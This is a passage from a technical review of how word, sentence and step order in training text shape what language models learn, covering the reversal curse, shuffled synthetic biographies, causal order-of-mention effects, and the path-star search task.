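| 100 million parameters, random share hidden | 11% | 7.9% |
| 100 million parameters, fixed share hidden | 3.4% | 2.7% |

Mistral's backward accuracy was about the same at the start and end of fine-tuning, so training on the passages seems to have taught it almost nothing in that direction. Hiding a random share of the tokens, which had solved the artificial task, brought only a modest gain on real text. It nearly doubled the small left-to-right model's backward accuracy but somewhat reduced its forward accuracy.

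*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also traces the problem to the training objective. After training on Berglund and colleagues' name-first facts, GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, answered about 80% of the reversed questions correctly, and Llama answered none. Because the two models differ in other ways too, a better comparison is Llama with and without BICO, a modified fine-tuning method that raised its accuracy by about 70 points.

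### Word order or the meaning of the relation

A model that fails to name the father of B might have trouble with word order or might not understand how "father" relates to "son". In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by training GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families. Most families appeared with both statements of each relationship, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For 500 test families, the models saw only one of the two statements.

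Suppose a model has read only "A is the father of B". To answer "Who is the son of A?", it must make an inference, but the names stay in the order it read them. The answer to "Who is the father of B?" is in the training text, but the question reverses the order of the names. With 2,000 training families, accuracy peaked above 95% on the inference questions and at around 50% on the reversed questions about stated facts. Even 50% is far above the near-zero accuracy in Berglund and colleagues' experiment, which had only 30 examples of facts in both orders.

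The models' gap between forward and reverse questions was as large for "friend" as for "father" and "son", even though friendship is symmetric and reversing it needs no second relation word. The gap almost vanished for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders. Word order therefore explains the failure much better than a misunderstanding of the relation does. The evidence comes from a few relations in template sentences and mostly from single training runs.

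The same experiments show that models have to learn to reverse a fact even when it is in the prompt. Zhu, Liu and colleagues gave models prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", using names the models had not seen. GPT-2 small, pretrained on ordinary text, completed 6% of these correctly. It completed fewer than 40% correctly after further training on 30,000 invented families, and about 99% after training on 50,000. They acknowledge that with so few names in the prompt, a model may succeed by shallow matching.

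In the models trained from scratch, increasing the number of families raised accuracy with new names in the prompt but lowered accuracy on inferences from stored facts, which fell below 5% at 200,000 families. Deeper networks recovered much of that loss, which suggests that the smaller ones had learned the rule but lacked the capacity to store the facts.

### Names and the things they stand for

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that ordinary left-to-right transformers can learn to reverse stored facts, but only if each person or thing is a single unit with its own learned vector. They trained networks of 1 to 18 layers on thousands of such entities, giving some facts in both directions and others in only one. On the missing directions, the networks scored between 0.81 and 0.975 in mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct first choice, 1/2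 for a correct second choice, and so on. These scores are somewhat inflated because Wang and Sun chose the best checkpoint of each run by its performance on the test facts. The impossibility proof of Zhu, Huang and colleagues does not cover these networks because it holds the vectors fixed.

When Wang and Sun gave the entities two-token names, like a first name and a surname, and let ten entities share each token, accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0%. They suggest two causes. Both are forms of what cognitive scientists call the binding problem, the problem of combining scattered information into one concept.

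One explanation is that the model represents the same name inconsistently. A transformer uses its early layers to recognise a name it reads and its late layers to produce one. If the two representations of Mary Stone are unconnected, what the network learns about her as an answer will not help when she is the subject of the question.

The other is entanglement, in which training on one entity disturbs another with a similar name. Let a and b be the representations of two entities, and α and β the patterns of activity in the layer that produces them. Wang and Sun show that a gradient step of size η on the loss L changes a by

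Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b.

The first term is the change that a needs. The second is a change meant for b, and it grows with the overlap between the two patterns.

To test these ideas, the researchers trained a network to predict the representation of the answer instead of the tokens of its name. This let the network reverse facts, but performance dropped as more entities shared each token, to near zero in some deeper networks. Adding a memory layer that keeps entities with different names separate improved the results considerably. Both designs require knowing in advance where the network represents an entity, or that every name belongs to a different entity, so neither is a general remedy yet.

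### Adding statements that contain no new facts

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the usual architecture and objective and changed only the training text. They added statements that relate each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

They prove that this works in a simplified one-layer transformer. Among the weights that fit the data, gradient descent tends towards those with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. A sketch with one pair, Alice and Bob, and weights of 0 or 1 shows why this matters. If the data require only the weight from Alice to Bob, adding a weight from Bob to Alice raises the nuclear norm from 1 to 2. If the data also require each name to predict itself, adding that weight lowers the norm from 2.24 to 2, because all four weights are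 then equal. The proof also assumes that the network already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented marriages. With the simple form "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to name Bob's wife. They then used a longer form, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six repetitions of the original fact that Alice's husband is Bob. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from about zero to about 50%. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" now had the same name, so the model could extend what it had learned about the wife of one to the other. The training text never included the statement that Bob's wife was Alice, but it did include the word "wife" with Alice as the answer.

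The longer form also lets a model take a shortcut by copying the name that follows "wife of". To measure this copying, Ma and colleagues checked how often the model said that Bob's wife was Bob. The error rate reached nearly 100% within a few training steps, fell to about 10% as the model began to learn the reversed facts, and later slowly rose again. With the plain statements, the error rate reached about 60%. The model learned to copy a visible name well before it learned to use a stored fact in reverse.

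Name length mattered as much here as Wang and Sun's account suggests. Accuracy in the reversed direction was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers and 10% when they were three tokens long.

### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in hidden tokens, in any order, using the visible tokens on both sides. Such models suffer much less from the reversal curse. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that training in both directions doesn't fully explain this. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to predict A when B is on the right, but the reversed question, "B is …", puts B on the left.

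Jeon and colleagues show that in a one-layer model, the support that B gives to A is the product of a stored weight from B to A and the attention from the hidden position to B. The attention depends on the tokens' positions, but the stored weight does not. Training with A hidden strengthens the stored weight, which the model can then use to answer a reversed question as long as some attention still reaches B. Left-to-right training on "A is B" strengthens only the weight from A to B, as in the table Θ.

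One-layer networks were trained on pairs of letters in a single order, then tested on the reversed pairs. The masked model scored between 34% and 56%, depending on sequence length, and a left-to-right model scored 0%. Reversed accuracy also depended on how the network encodes position. On ten-token sequences, it was 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the stored content; 43.1% with RoPE, a common method that affects only attention; and 99.8% with ALiBi, which affects attention more simply.

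They also fine-tuned larger models on facts in one direction. T-REx, in the table below, is a collection of entities, relations and descriptions, and the last column is for models that learned to give the child when asked about the parent:

| Model | Type | T-REx, trained direction | T-REx, reversed | Parent and child, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% | 48.3% |
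| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Left to right | 87.3% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Left to right | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Left to right | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Dream does worse than LLaDA on T-REx, possibly because its developers started from a left-to-right model. Jeon and colleagues included Qwen 3.5 because it is built for reasoning, but they limited answers to 32 tokens, which left it little room to reason. Writing out more steps would help only if the model could first recall the fact. A model that cannot recall Alice from Bob can work out the answer once Alice's name appears in the text, but something other than Bob has to cause it to appear.

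### One stored fact or two

A model that answers in both directions might have one representation of the fact, or it might have learned each direction separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated which was true of two kinds of model. They studied BERT, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, and Gemma 3, a left-to-right model that they trained to read a passage with words hidden and then write it out in full.

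Both methods helped. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, BERT answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly and Gemma 45.0%. When Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated the training without ever hiding A, so that neither model had to predict A from B, reversed accuracy fell to 0% for both. Training on A and B together was not enough for the models to answer reversed questions, even when attention ran in both directions.

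They also compared the models' internal activations when giving B in answer to A and when giving A in answer to B. If both answers came from one representation, these activations should be more alike than those for unrelated facts, but they were far apart. A probe also found no characteristic change in activations between a fact and its reverse. In Gemma, this change looked like the change between unrelated facts, and in BERT, it looked like the change between two facts about the same entity. The probe could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link remains possible.

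These results are compatible with Jeon and colleagues' account of shared storage. In that account, "… is B" and "B is …" share the weight from B to A. Training has to adjust the weight from A to B separately. Masked training makes a model reversible by sometimes hiding A and sometimes hiding B, so that the model learns both weights.

### What recall in one direction means for derivations

The reversal curse shows that recall from the weights follows the order of the training text. It can't directly show whether models follow the order of derivation, because in a sentence like "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", neither half is derived from the other. If recall of derived statements also follows text order, a model that always reads a conclusion before its premise will be better at recalling the premise from the conclusion than the reverse, even though the writer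 derived the conclusion from the premise.

The invented families come closer to a derivation, because "B is the son of A" follows from "A is the father of B". Zhu, Liu and colleagues' models could give that unstated conclusion from a premise they had learned, as long as the question kept the names in their original order. This may involve less inference than it seems to, because if A's name appeared with only one other person's, a model could answer by recalling that person, whatever the relation.

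Longer derivations from stored facts are harder. Zhu, Huang and colleagues extend their analysis to a model that has learned "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate texts, and find that it struggles to conclude that A leads to C unless it writes out the step through B. Wang and Sun trained networks on separate statements such as "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", then asked for values up to three steps away from the known ones. Finding Z requires a reversal, because the statement about the sum ends with Z and the question begins with it. Standard transformers failed, but the network with the memory layer and predicted representations did well.

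The reversal curse also limits the scope of the easiest-source hypothesis. A fact stored in the weights helps a model predict text only in the directions that training has made usable. When a left-to-right model is trained on "A is B", it never has to predict A from B, so the training loss doesn't reward learning to do so, even if it would be useful later. A failure to reverse a fact is therefore not evidence that the model relies on derivations rather than shortcuts.

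## Experiments on sentence order in training text

The reversal curse concerns the order of names within a single statement. Documents also tend to put whole sentences in a usual order. For example, an encyclopedia entry gives a person's birth before their career. A model that always reads the two in this order can learn to predict the career from the birth date, even though the career doesn't follow from it. Several experiments have changed the order of sentences in training text to test whether models connect a fact to its subject or to the preceding text.

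### The biography experiments

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The city of work is always the employer's headquarters city, and the other attributes are independent and random. Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and each sentence follows one of about 50 templates. In the basic version, each person has one biography, the attributes always come in the order above, and the name appears only in the first sentence.

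They trained a GPT-2-style network from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The network had memorised the biographies. Given the text up to an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, which always came first after the name. A larger network trained on every biography 1,350 times did no better.

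Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies and kept the training settings the same. The last column of this table comes from a probe, explained below.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly | Employer readable before the first attribute |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 9.7% | about 2% |
| One, random order | 4.4% | 21.4% |
| Five, same sentences in random orders | 70% | 97.0% |
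| Five, reworded, fixed order | 41% | 5.5% |
| Five, reworded, random orders | 96.6% | 99.9% |

Shuffling the sentences in each biography once lowered accuracy from 9.7% to 4.4%. Training the network on five orders for each person instead of one raised it to 70%. Rewording the biographies without shuffling them raised accuracy from 9.7% to 41%.

### Where in the text an attribute becomes readable

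Allen-Zhu and Li used position probing to find out what the network had learned. They fed it a biography and, at the tokens just before each of the six attributes, trained a probe to predict all the remaining attributes from the network's last layer. They left the network unchanged except for a small adjustment to its input vectors. If the probe can predict the employer when the network has processed little more than the name, the network has connected the employer to the name. If the probe succeeds only just before the employer appears, the network needs the sentences in between.

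When each person had one biography, with the facts in a fixed order, the employer could not be read from the network until the token just before it, where accuracy jumped from about 2% to nearly 100%. The network had learned something like "a person born on this date, in this city, who attended this university, works here". This works because the birth date and city, which come before the employer, identify the person about as well as the name does. With 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 cities, fewer than 1% of the people share both with anyone else. A question contains only the name, so the network has none of these other facts to predict from.

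When the order is random, the name always comes before the employer, but the birth date and birth city both come before it in only a third of the copies. A single shuffle doesn't have this effect because each person still has only one order, which the network can memorise. The 21.4% in the table is misleading because the employer is the first attribute in a sixth of the shuffled biographies. A probe that could read only the next attribute, and otherwise guessed the most common employer, would therefore score about 18%.

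Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a partial shuffle. They grouped the sentences into three pairs, such as university and major, and shuffled the pairs but kept the order within each one. The probe then identified the second attribute of a pair much more accurately once the first had appeared, which means the network had kept the connections between attributes whose order stayed fixed.

The results of a second probe, which gave the network only a name, correlated closely with its accuracy on the questions. A network with bidirectional attention, trained to fill in hidden words, also failed on most attributes. It linked each word to its most closely related neighbour, such as a city to its state.

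When the training text always has the same order, a model can reach equally low loss by predicting a person's employer from their name or from the birth date and city in earlier sentences. Shuffling the sentences makes the earlier ones unreliable for predicting the employer. Other changes can also favor the name, even when the order stays fixed. When Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the full name in every sentence of the five reworded biographies, the employer could be read from the model before the first attribute 98.1% of the time, up from 5.5%. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training gave 86.6% accuracy on questions about the other half, even with only one fixed-order biography per person.

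Rewording and shuffling some people's biographies can also improve accuracy on other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added five reworded and shuffled biographies for each of 100,000 new people, and accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though their biographies had not changed. Adding ordinary prose instead didn't help. Varied text about some people apparently teaches a network to store facts about others under their names, if the texts are similar in form.

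### Later work on varied text

In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) looked for the same weakness in a pretrained model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Wikipedia summaries of films and questions about them. When they moved a sentence further down the summaries, the model became worse at answering questions about it, even though it had memorised the documents almost perfectly. Shuffling the sentences during training raised the share of exactly correct answers from 14.9% to 24.4%. Replacing random input tokens with other tokens instead raised it to 30.4%. This also makes earlier text a less reliable source, but keeps the sentences in order.

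But shuffling did not always help. On medical text it lowered accuracy from 8.9% to 5.6%, and on synthetic biographies it did worse than any other method. Saito and colleagues suspect that the model had not finished learning the shuffled biographies. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) found a similar drawback in very small transformers. They placed 100 invented pairs of tokens in ten kinds of filler text, and varied the filler and the pairs' positions separately. The networks took longer to learn the pairs when each pair appeared in more contexts. But with too few contexts, some networks never learned to recall a pair in a new context, however long they trained. When training time was short, an intermediate amount of variety worked best.

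A model can memorise facts through repetition and still answer questions about them. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model memorise invented facts, each written as a subject, a meaningless token and an object. After 20 passes, it correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions about them. One pass of fine-tuning on half of the facts, with a single wording of the question, raised this to 76%, and more thorough memorisation beforehand led to better results. Only the subject distinguishes one fact from another in this format, so the model has no neighbouring sentence to rely on. Unlike Allen-Zhu and Li's networks, it had also been trained on a great deal of ordinary text beforehand.

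Researchers who build synthetic biographies now commonly vary the text. A later instalment of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), uses new sentence templates each time a person's biography appears in training. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) includes all 24 orders of its four-sentence biographies to remove cues from sentence order.

### Order of mention and cause

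The attributes in the biographies were mostly independent of each other. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) studied events that do depend on each other. They created a hidden network of 100 numbered events, some of which cause others, and generated 36,000 short training texts about the order in which events happened. Two versions of the texts gave the same information, but one always named the earlier event first ("event40 happened before event28") and another always named the later event first ("event28 happened after event40").

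They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on one version or the other and tested it on pairs in which X causes Y. The model had to choose between "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and no causal relation, so guessing would score 33%. The causal statements named the cause first in half of the tests and the effect first in the other half, as in "Y is caused by X".

| Event named first in training | Accuracy when the test names the cause first | Accuracy when the test names the effect first |
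|---|---|---|
| The earlier one | 92.6% | 1.9% |
| The later one | 0% | 100% |

Joshi and colleagues call this the position heuristic, meaning that the model treats the event mentioned first as the cause. The scoring suggests a simpler description, which is that the model learned which event number follows which, much as in the reversal curse. The model's choice was the statement whose final event number it gave the highest probability. A model that has learned only that "event28" comes after "event40" will favour "event40 causes event28" and "event40 is caused by event28" equally. Two of their checks support this description. When they replaced the correct causal statement with an unrelated one, such as "X is related to Y", the results hardly changed. When they mixed both word orders in every option, the model trained on earlier-first sentences named the true cause only 23% of the time,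 which is below chance, so it seems to have learned no stable belief about causes.

Larger versions of the model, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, behaved the same way, but rewriting as few as a tenth of the training sentences to name the events in the opposite order reduced the gap between the two tests. When the order was fully randomised, the 7-billion-parameter model was 77% accurate at inferring that a later event does not cause an earlier one, compared with 50% for guessing.

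Randomising the order of mention revealed another error, the post hoc fallacy. The models now tended to identify an event as the cause of whatever happened after it, and larger models did so more often. Reordering sentences cannot remove this confound, because causes do come before their effects. The error became less common when Joshi and colleagues added explicit statements that some events cause others and some do not. Counterfactual statements, about whether one event would have happened without another, were not enough. After training on these, the 7-billion-parameter model identified causes 29% of the time, no better than guessing.

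Ordinary text gives the position heuristic some support, though far less than these training sets did. Joshi and colleagues took 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking causing cancer, and counted how often each event came first when both appeared close together in the Pile, a large public training corpus. The cause came first 61% of the time.

Later models still rely on order of mention when they read a story in a prompt. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on short narratives that stated every causal link outright. The models did well when the narrative presented causes before effects and worse when it presented effects first, even when they reasoned step by step. People who read a sample of 100 narratives recovered the right causal order for 98% of them, which suggests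 that the narratives were not ambiguous.

Accuracy recovered when GPT-4o first listed all the causal links and Yamin and colleagues took the answer directly from that list. The improvement disappeared when they gave the model its list together with the narrative. GPT-4o could therefore extract the links from the text but did not use them when an easier cue was available. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (2025) tested several models of the same generation and also found that their causal judgements changed with word order.

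Relying on order of mention can also be useful. According to *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), the open model OLMo-2-7B learns early in pretraining to find facts in a prompt by their place in the sequence, regardless of the names and details they contain.

### Reordering premises and steps

The next experiments apply shuffling to derivations, where some sentences do depend on others. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called order-centric augmentation. It starts from logic problems that give a set of premises and ask whether a conclusion follows. Since the premises are independent of each other, the method adds a copy of each problem with the premises in random order and the same answer.

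The steps of a solution can't be reordered as freely, because some steps need the results of others. The datasets have no worked solutions, so GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, is given the correct answer to each problem and writes a solution. It then lists the premises and earlier steps that each step uses. From these lists, He and colleagues draw a graph with an arrow from each step to every step that needs its result. A new order is valid if no step comes before one it needs. For example, suppose steps 1 and 2 use only premises, step 3 uses step 1, and step 4 uses steps 2 and 3. Of the 24 possible orders, only 1-2-3-4, 2-1-3-4 and 1-3-2-4 are valid.

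They fine-tuned three models on each of three datasets and tested them on problems with the premises in their original order and in random order. These are averages over the datasets, before and after adding the reordered copies:

| Model | Premises shuffled in training: original-order test | Premises shuffled in training: shuffled test | Steps reordered in training: original-order test | Steps reordered in training: shuffled test |
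|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.9% → 70.7% | 61.8% → 69.0% | 66.5% → 68.6% | 64.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.9% → 63.1% | 52.9% → 62.6% | 64.6% → 66.3% | 61.6% → 63.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2% → 58.7% | 44.5% → 58.4% | 65.1% → 68.1% | 62.9% → 67.4% |

Shuffling the premises in the training text helped about as much on problems in the original order as on shuffled ones. The models had little trouble with shuffled premises in the first place, so most of the gain must have come from something other than learning to handle an unfamiliar order. Perhaps the models learned to rely on the content of the premises rather than their position. He and colleagues found that shuffling still helped when they compared models after equal amounts of training, which rules out longer training as the explanation. But extra variety of any kind might have had a similar effect, and they did not compare shuffling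 the premises with rewording them in a fixed order.

The results for steps are more direct evidence about dependence. When He and colleagues shuffled the steps without regard to the graph, accuracy was usually lower than with valid reordering. The largest drops were on FOLIO, where few solutions allow much reordering. On its shuffled test, Llama 3 fell from 76.9% to 69.2% and Llama 2 from 73.9% to 69.2%. Solutions in the other two datasets allow more reordering, and the differences there were mostly within three points and sometimes favoured random shuffling. Reordering therefore seems to help as long as each step still comes after the steps it depends on, so that the model can use them.

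Reordering both premises and steps usually gave lower accuracy than reordering the steps alone. For premise reordering, accuracy on one dataset rose from 77% with one shuffled copy per problem to 83% with three, then fell to 78% with five.

Shuffling was harmful in Lin and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, where it kept the network from learning to calculate step by step. The results may differ because of how much work each model had to do at once. In the biographies, an attribute depends on one name, and He and colleagues' models could write out their steps. Lin and colleagues' network had to sort the lines and calculate the result before producing a single token. Shuffling can remove one shortcut, but if the derivation is then too hard to learn, the network will learn another shortcut instead.

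The order in which a model writes its reasoning steps has no obvious advantage over other valid orders. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared reasoning traces from two Qwen3 models with other valid orderings of the same steps. The original order ranked near the middle on the paper's measures of faithfulness and efficiency.

*CRoS* (2026) takes the opposite approach to He and colleagues and trains models so that order matters more. It scrambles the lines of a trace and uses a frozen copy of the model to measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. A larger drop earns a greater reward; the reasoning is that scrambling a trace that really influences the answer should weaken that influence. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found that models without such training can often still extract the answer from shuffled lines. But the reward measures sensitivity to order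 rather than dependence on the steps. Swapping two independent steps should make no difference to a model that uses both, and a model that is merely unaccustomed to scrambled text could earn the reward without using either.

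## Experiments on multi-step answers with the answer partly shown

Shuffling a text removes shortcuts that depend on its usual order. Teacher forcing trains a model to predict each step of a multi-step answer from the correct earlier steps, which creates another kind of shortcut. If each step is easy to predict from the one before, the model can fit nearly all of the answer without learning how to work it out.

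### A path-star graph worked by hand

The path-star task isolates this problem. A path-star graph has a central start node with several arms of equal length. The prompt lists the edges in random order and then gives the start and the goal, which is the last node of one arm. The model has to write the path from start to goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms of four nodes, counting the start as part of each arm:

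`4 → 8 → 2 → 7`

`4 → 9 → 1 → 3`

`4 → 5 → 10 → 6`

The numbers are only names. The model sees the nine edges in a random order, such as this one:

`5→10, 8→2, 4→9, 1→3, 2→7, 10→6, 4→8, 9→1, 4→5; start 4, goal 7`

The model must write 4, 8, 2, 7. The 4 copies the start. The 8 is the only real choice, because edges also lead from 4 to 5 and 9. The simplest way to choose it is to work backwards from the goal. The only edge into 7 comes from 2, the only edge into 2 comes from 8, and 8 is next to the start. Following all three arms outwards to find the one that ends at 7 would also work.

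Predicting the rest of the path takes no search. When the model learns to predict the 2, it already has the 8 as input from teacher forcing, and only one edge leaves 8. It can look up 7 from 2 in the same way. A model that guesses among the three arms and then looks up one edge at a time has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, on the 8 and no loss on the other nodes, so only the loss on the 8 can still train it to search.

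Text order and derivation order differ here, although the path seems to run forward one step at a time. The 2 is written after the 8, but the derivation starts at the goal and uses the 2 to find the 8.

### The Clever Hans cheat

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the one-edge look-up the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. They trained three models on 200,000 graphs of one shape at a time: a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba (a recurrent network). On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the right arm about as often as guessing would. All three had fitted the training paths perfectly on graphs with up to ten arms, so too little training doesn't explain the failure. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) repeated the test on graphs with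 five arms, and its left-to-right model did no better.

Bachmann and Nagarajan checked that the models were using the cheat by giving them a random neighbour of the start as the first step. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed the arm from that neighbour to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

They then changed the training in two ways. In teacherless training, they replaced the path in the input with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the prompt alone. In reversed training, they kept teacher forcing but had the model write the path from goal to start. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, counting the start as one of the nodes in each arm:

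| Graph | Guessing | Ordinary training | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Teacherless training either worked almost perfectly or failed completely. When it failed, it was usually because the model couldn't fit even the training data. When it worked, the model learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, which suggests it was working backwards from the goal. Reversing the path makes the task easy because every node is then one look-up away from the node just shown, and this look-up is no longer a cheat but the way one would derive the path.

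The cheat seems to hurt the model by removing the training signal that the other nodes would provide. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node after the start, so that it couldn't cheat, it still guessed. The rest of the path could have taught it the intermediate steps of the search, but a model that can look up those nodes can predict them without learning the steps.

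They argue that the first node is hard to learn alone because a partly correct method doesn't improve the prediction. If the method has four steps and training could put any of ten operations at each step, only one of the 10,000 combinations improves the prediction. They concede that the search would be far shorter for a model that already tends to repeat one operation, since it would have only ten methods to try. Nichani and colleagues' mutual-information result doesn't help much here, because no single token in the prompt indicates which arm is right.

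### Beyond the architecture, or hard to learn?

Frydenlund's 2024 paper proves that a transformer can represent the solution by giving a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. A working program therefore shows that some setting of the weights would do the task. The simplest programs move information along every arm at once, one edge at a time. The causal mask complicates this because a left-to-right model needs different rules for an edge that comes before the edge it connects to and one that comes after. In the example, 8→2 comes before 2→7, but 4→8 comes after 8→2.

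The models did not learn such a solution in training. With shuffled edges, none of Frydenlund's 11 ordinary left-to-right training runs succeeded at any of four graph sizes. All of them succeeded when the question came before the graph and each arm's edges stayed together, but this arrangement allows its own shortcut. The first node of the correct arm is always the same distance before the goal, so a model can find it by counting back from the goal.

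Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then got small left-to-right models to learn the task with the edges fully shuffled. Ordinary training still failed on a graph of only nine nodes, even with a constant supply of new examples. Several changes to the supervision worked:

- hiding or replacing some of the path nodes that the model sees in training;
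- having the model rank all the remaining nodes of the path at each position;
- training on graphs with branching arms, then testing on ordinary path-star graphs;
- mixing arms of different lengths;
- letting the prompt name any node on the arm as the goal.

With the last change, if the prompt in the example gives 8 as the goal, the model can copy its first choice from the prompt. If the goal is 2, the model needs one look-up to make that choice, and if the goal is 7, it needs two. The model can therefore learn the search one step at a time. It can still cheat on the rest of the path as easily as before, so blocking the cheat cannot be essential to learning the search.

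Frydenlund's explanation is that all of these changes break the search into smaller searches of the same kind. Hiding nodes does this and also blocks the cheat. When the 8 is hidden, the model has to predict the 2 from the goal, and that prediction is the first part of the backward search that finds the 8.

An experiment by Frydenlund supports this explanation. Models had to first write out a list pairing the first node of each arm with its last. They learned to list the first nodes in numerical order but usually failed to give each arm's last node, and they learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Finding the end of a given arm doesn't require choosing between arms, so the hard part seems to be chaining several look-ups within one prediction. This weakens the case for treating the task as a test of planning.

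The solutions work only on small graphs, with two to five arms of at most 15 nodes, and become less reliable as the graphs grow. They can also depend on the setup. Varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to Bachmann and Nagarajan's, with a fixed dataset and the question after the graph. Frydenlund takes this fragility as a sign that the problem will matter less in complex tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture the opposite for stories, where a writer has to plan a twist before setting it up. Neither view was tested on ordinary text.

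Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how long a search models can discover when training rewards only the correct first node. Each model trained on arms of a single length, so it had no shorter searches to build on. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters succeeded when the arms had three nodes after the start, as in the worked example, and failed when they had four. Xu and colleagues present this as contradicting the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, but Bachmann and Nagarajan's arms had at least four nodes after the start, so the two results agree.

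Much larger models did only a little better. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five nodes after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached seven when it had examples in its prompt and could not write out any reasoning. This measure is generous, because a model succeeded if it did detectably better than chance for at least one of the numbers of arms tested.

The language models that learned the search on arms of five nodes could also use it on arms of up to eight. Models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing. The networks can therefore carry out longer searches than they can learn from training on those searches alone.

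### Orders that make an answer learnable

Writing the answer backwards solved the problem in the path-star task. In *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025) looked for good orders for writing the answer without knowing in advance how it is derived. They built six tasks in which each output y depends on the previous output and one new input x. In the first task, each output is the sum of the two, or zero if that sum is negative.

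With inputs 3, −5 and 4, the outputs are 3, 0 and 4. In forward order, each output takes one addition. In reverse order, the model has to run through all the inputs before it can write the final 4. The 0 it writes next doesn't determine the previous output, since any previous output up to 5 would have given 0.

Sato and colleagues trained a six-layer GPT-2-style network on 100,000 examples of each task and counted an answer as correct only if all 20 outputs were right:

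| New output, from input x and previous output y | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| x + y, with negative results set to zero | 99.6% | 5.6% |
| x² + y², modulo N | 100% | 0.1% |
| A triangle wave of x + y | 100% | 0.2% |
| A small neural network applied to x and y, modulo N | 100% | 9.4% |
| A sine wave of x + y, modulo N | 100% | 6.2% |
| y³ + x, modulo N | 100% | 1.6% |

These tasks offer few shortcuts, so the low scores have a different cause from those in the path-star task. In reverse order, the model has to do the whole calculation to predict the first token, and it has no easier source to use.

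Their method finds a good order by comparing how quickly the loss falls. They put the same answers in many different orders, train a small transformer on the mixture for one or two passes, and see which order has the lowest loss on new examples. One run can compare up to 10,080 orders. The method first rearranges large blocks of the answer, then refines the order within each block. On the first task, it found the forward order among the more than six billion possible orders of 13 outputs. For longer answers, it generally had to start from orders that already had some of the right structure.

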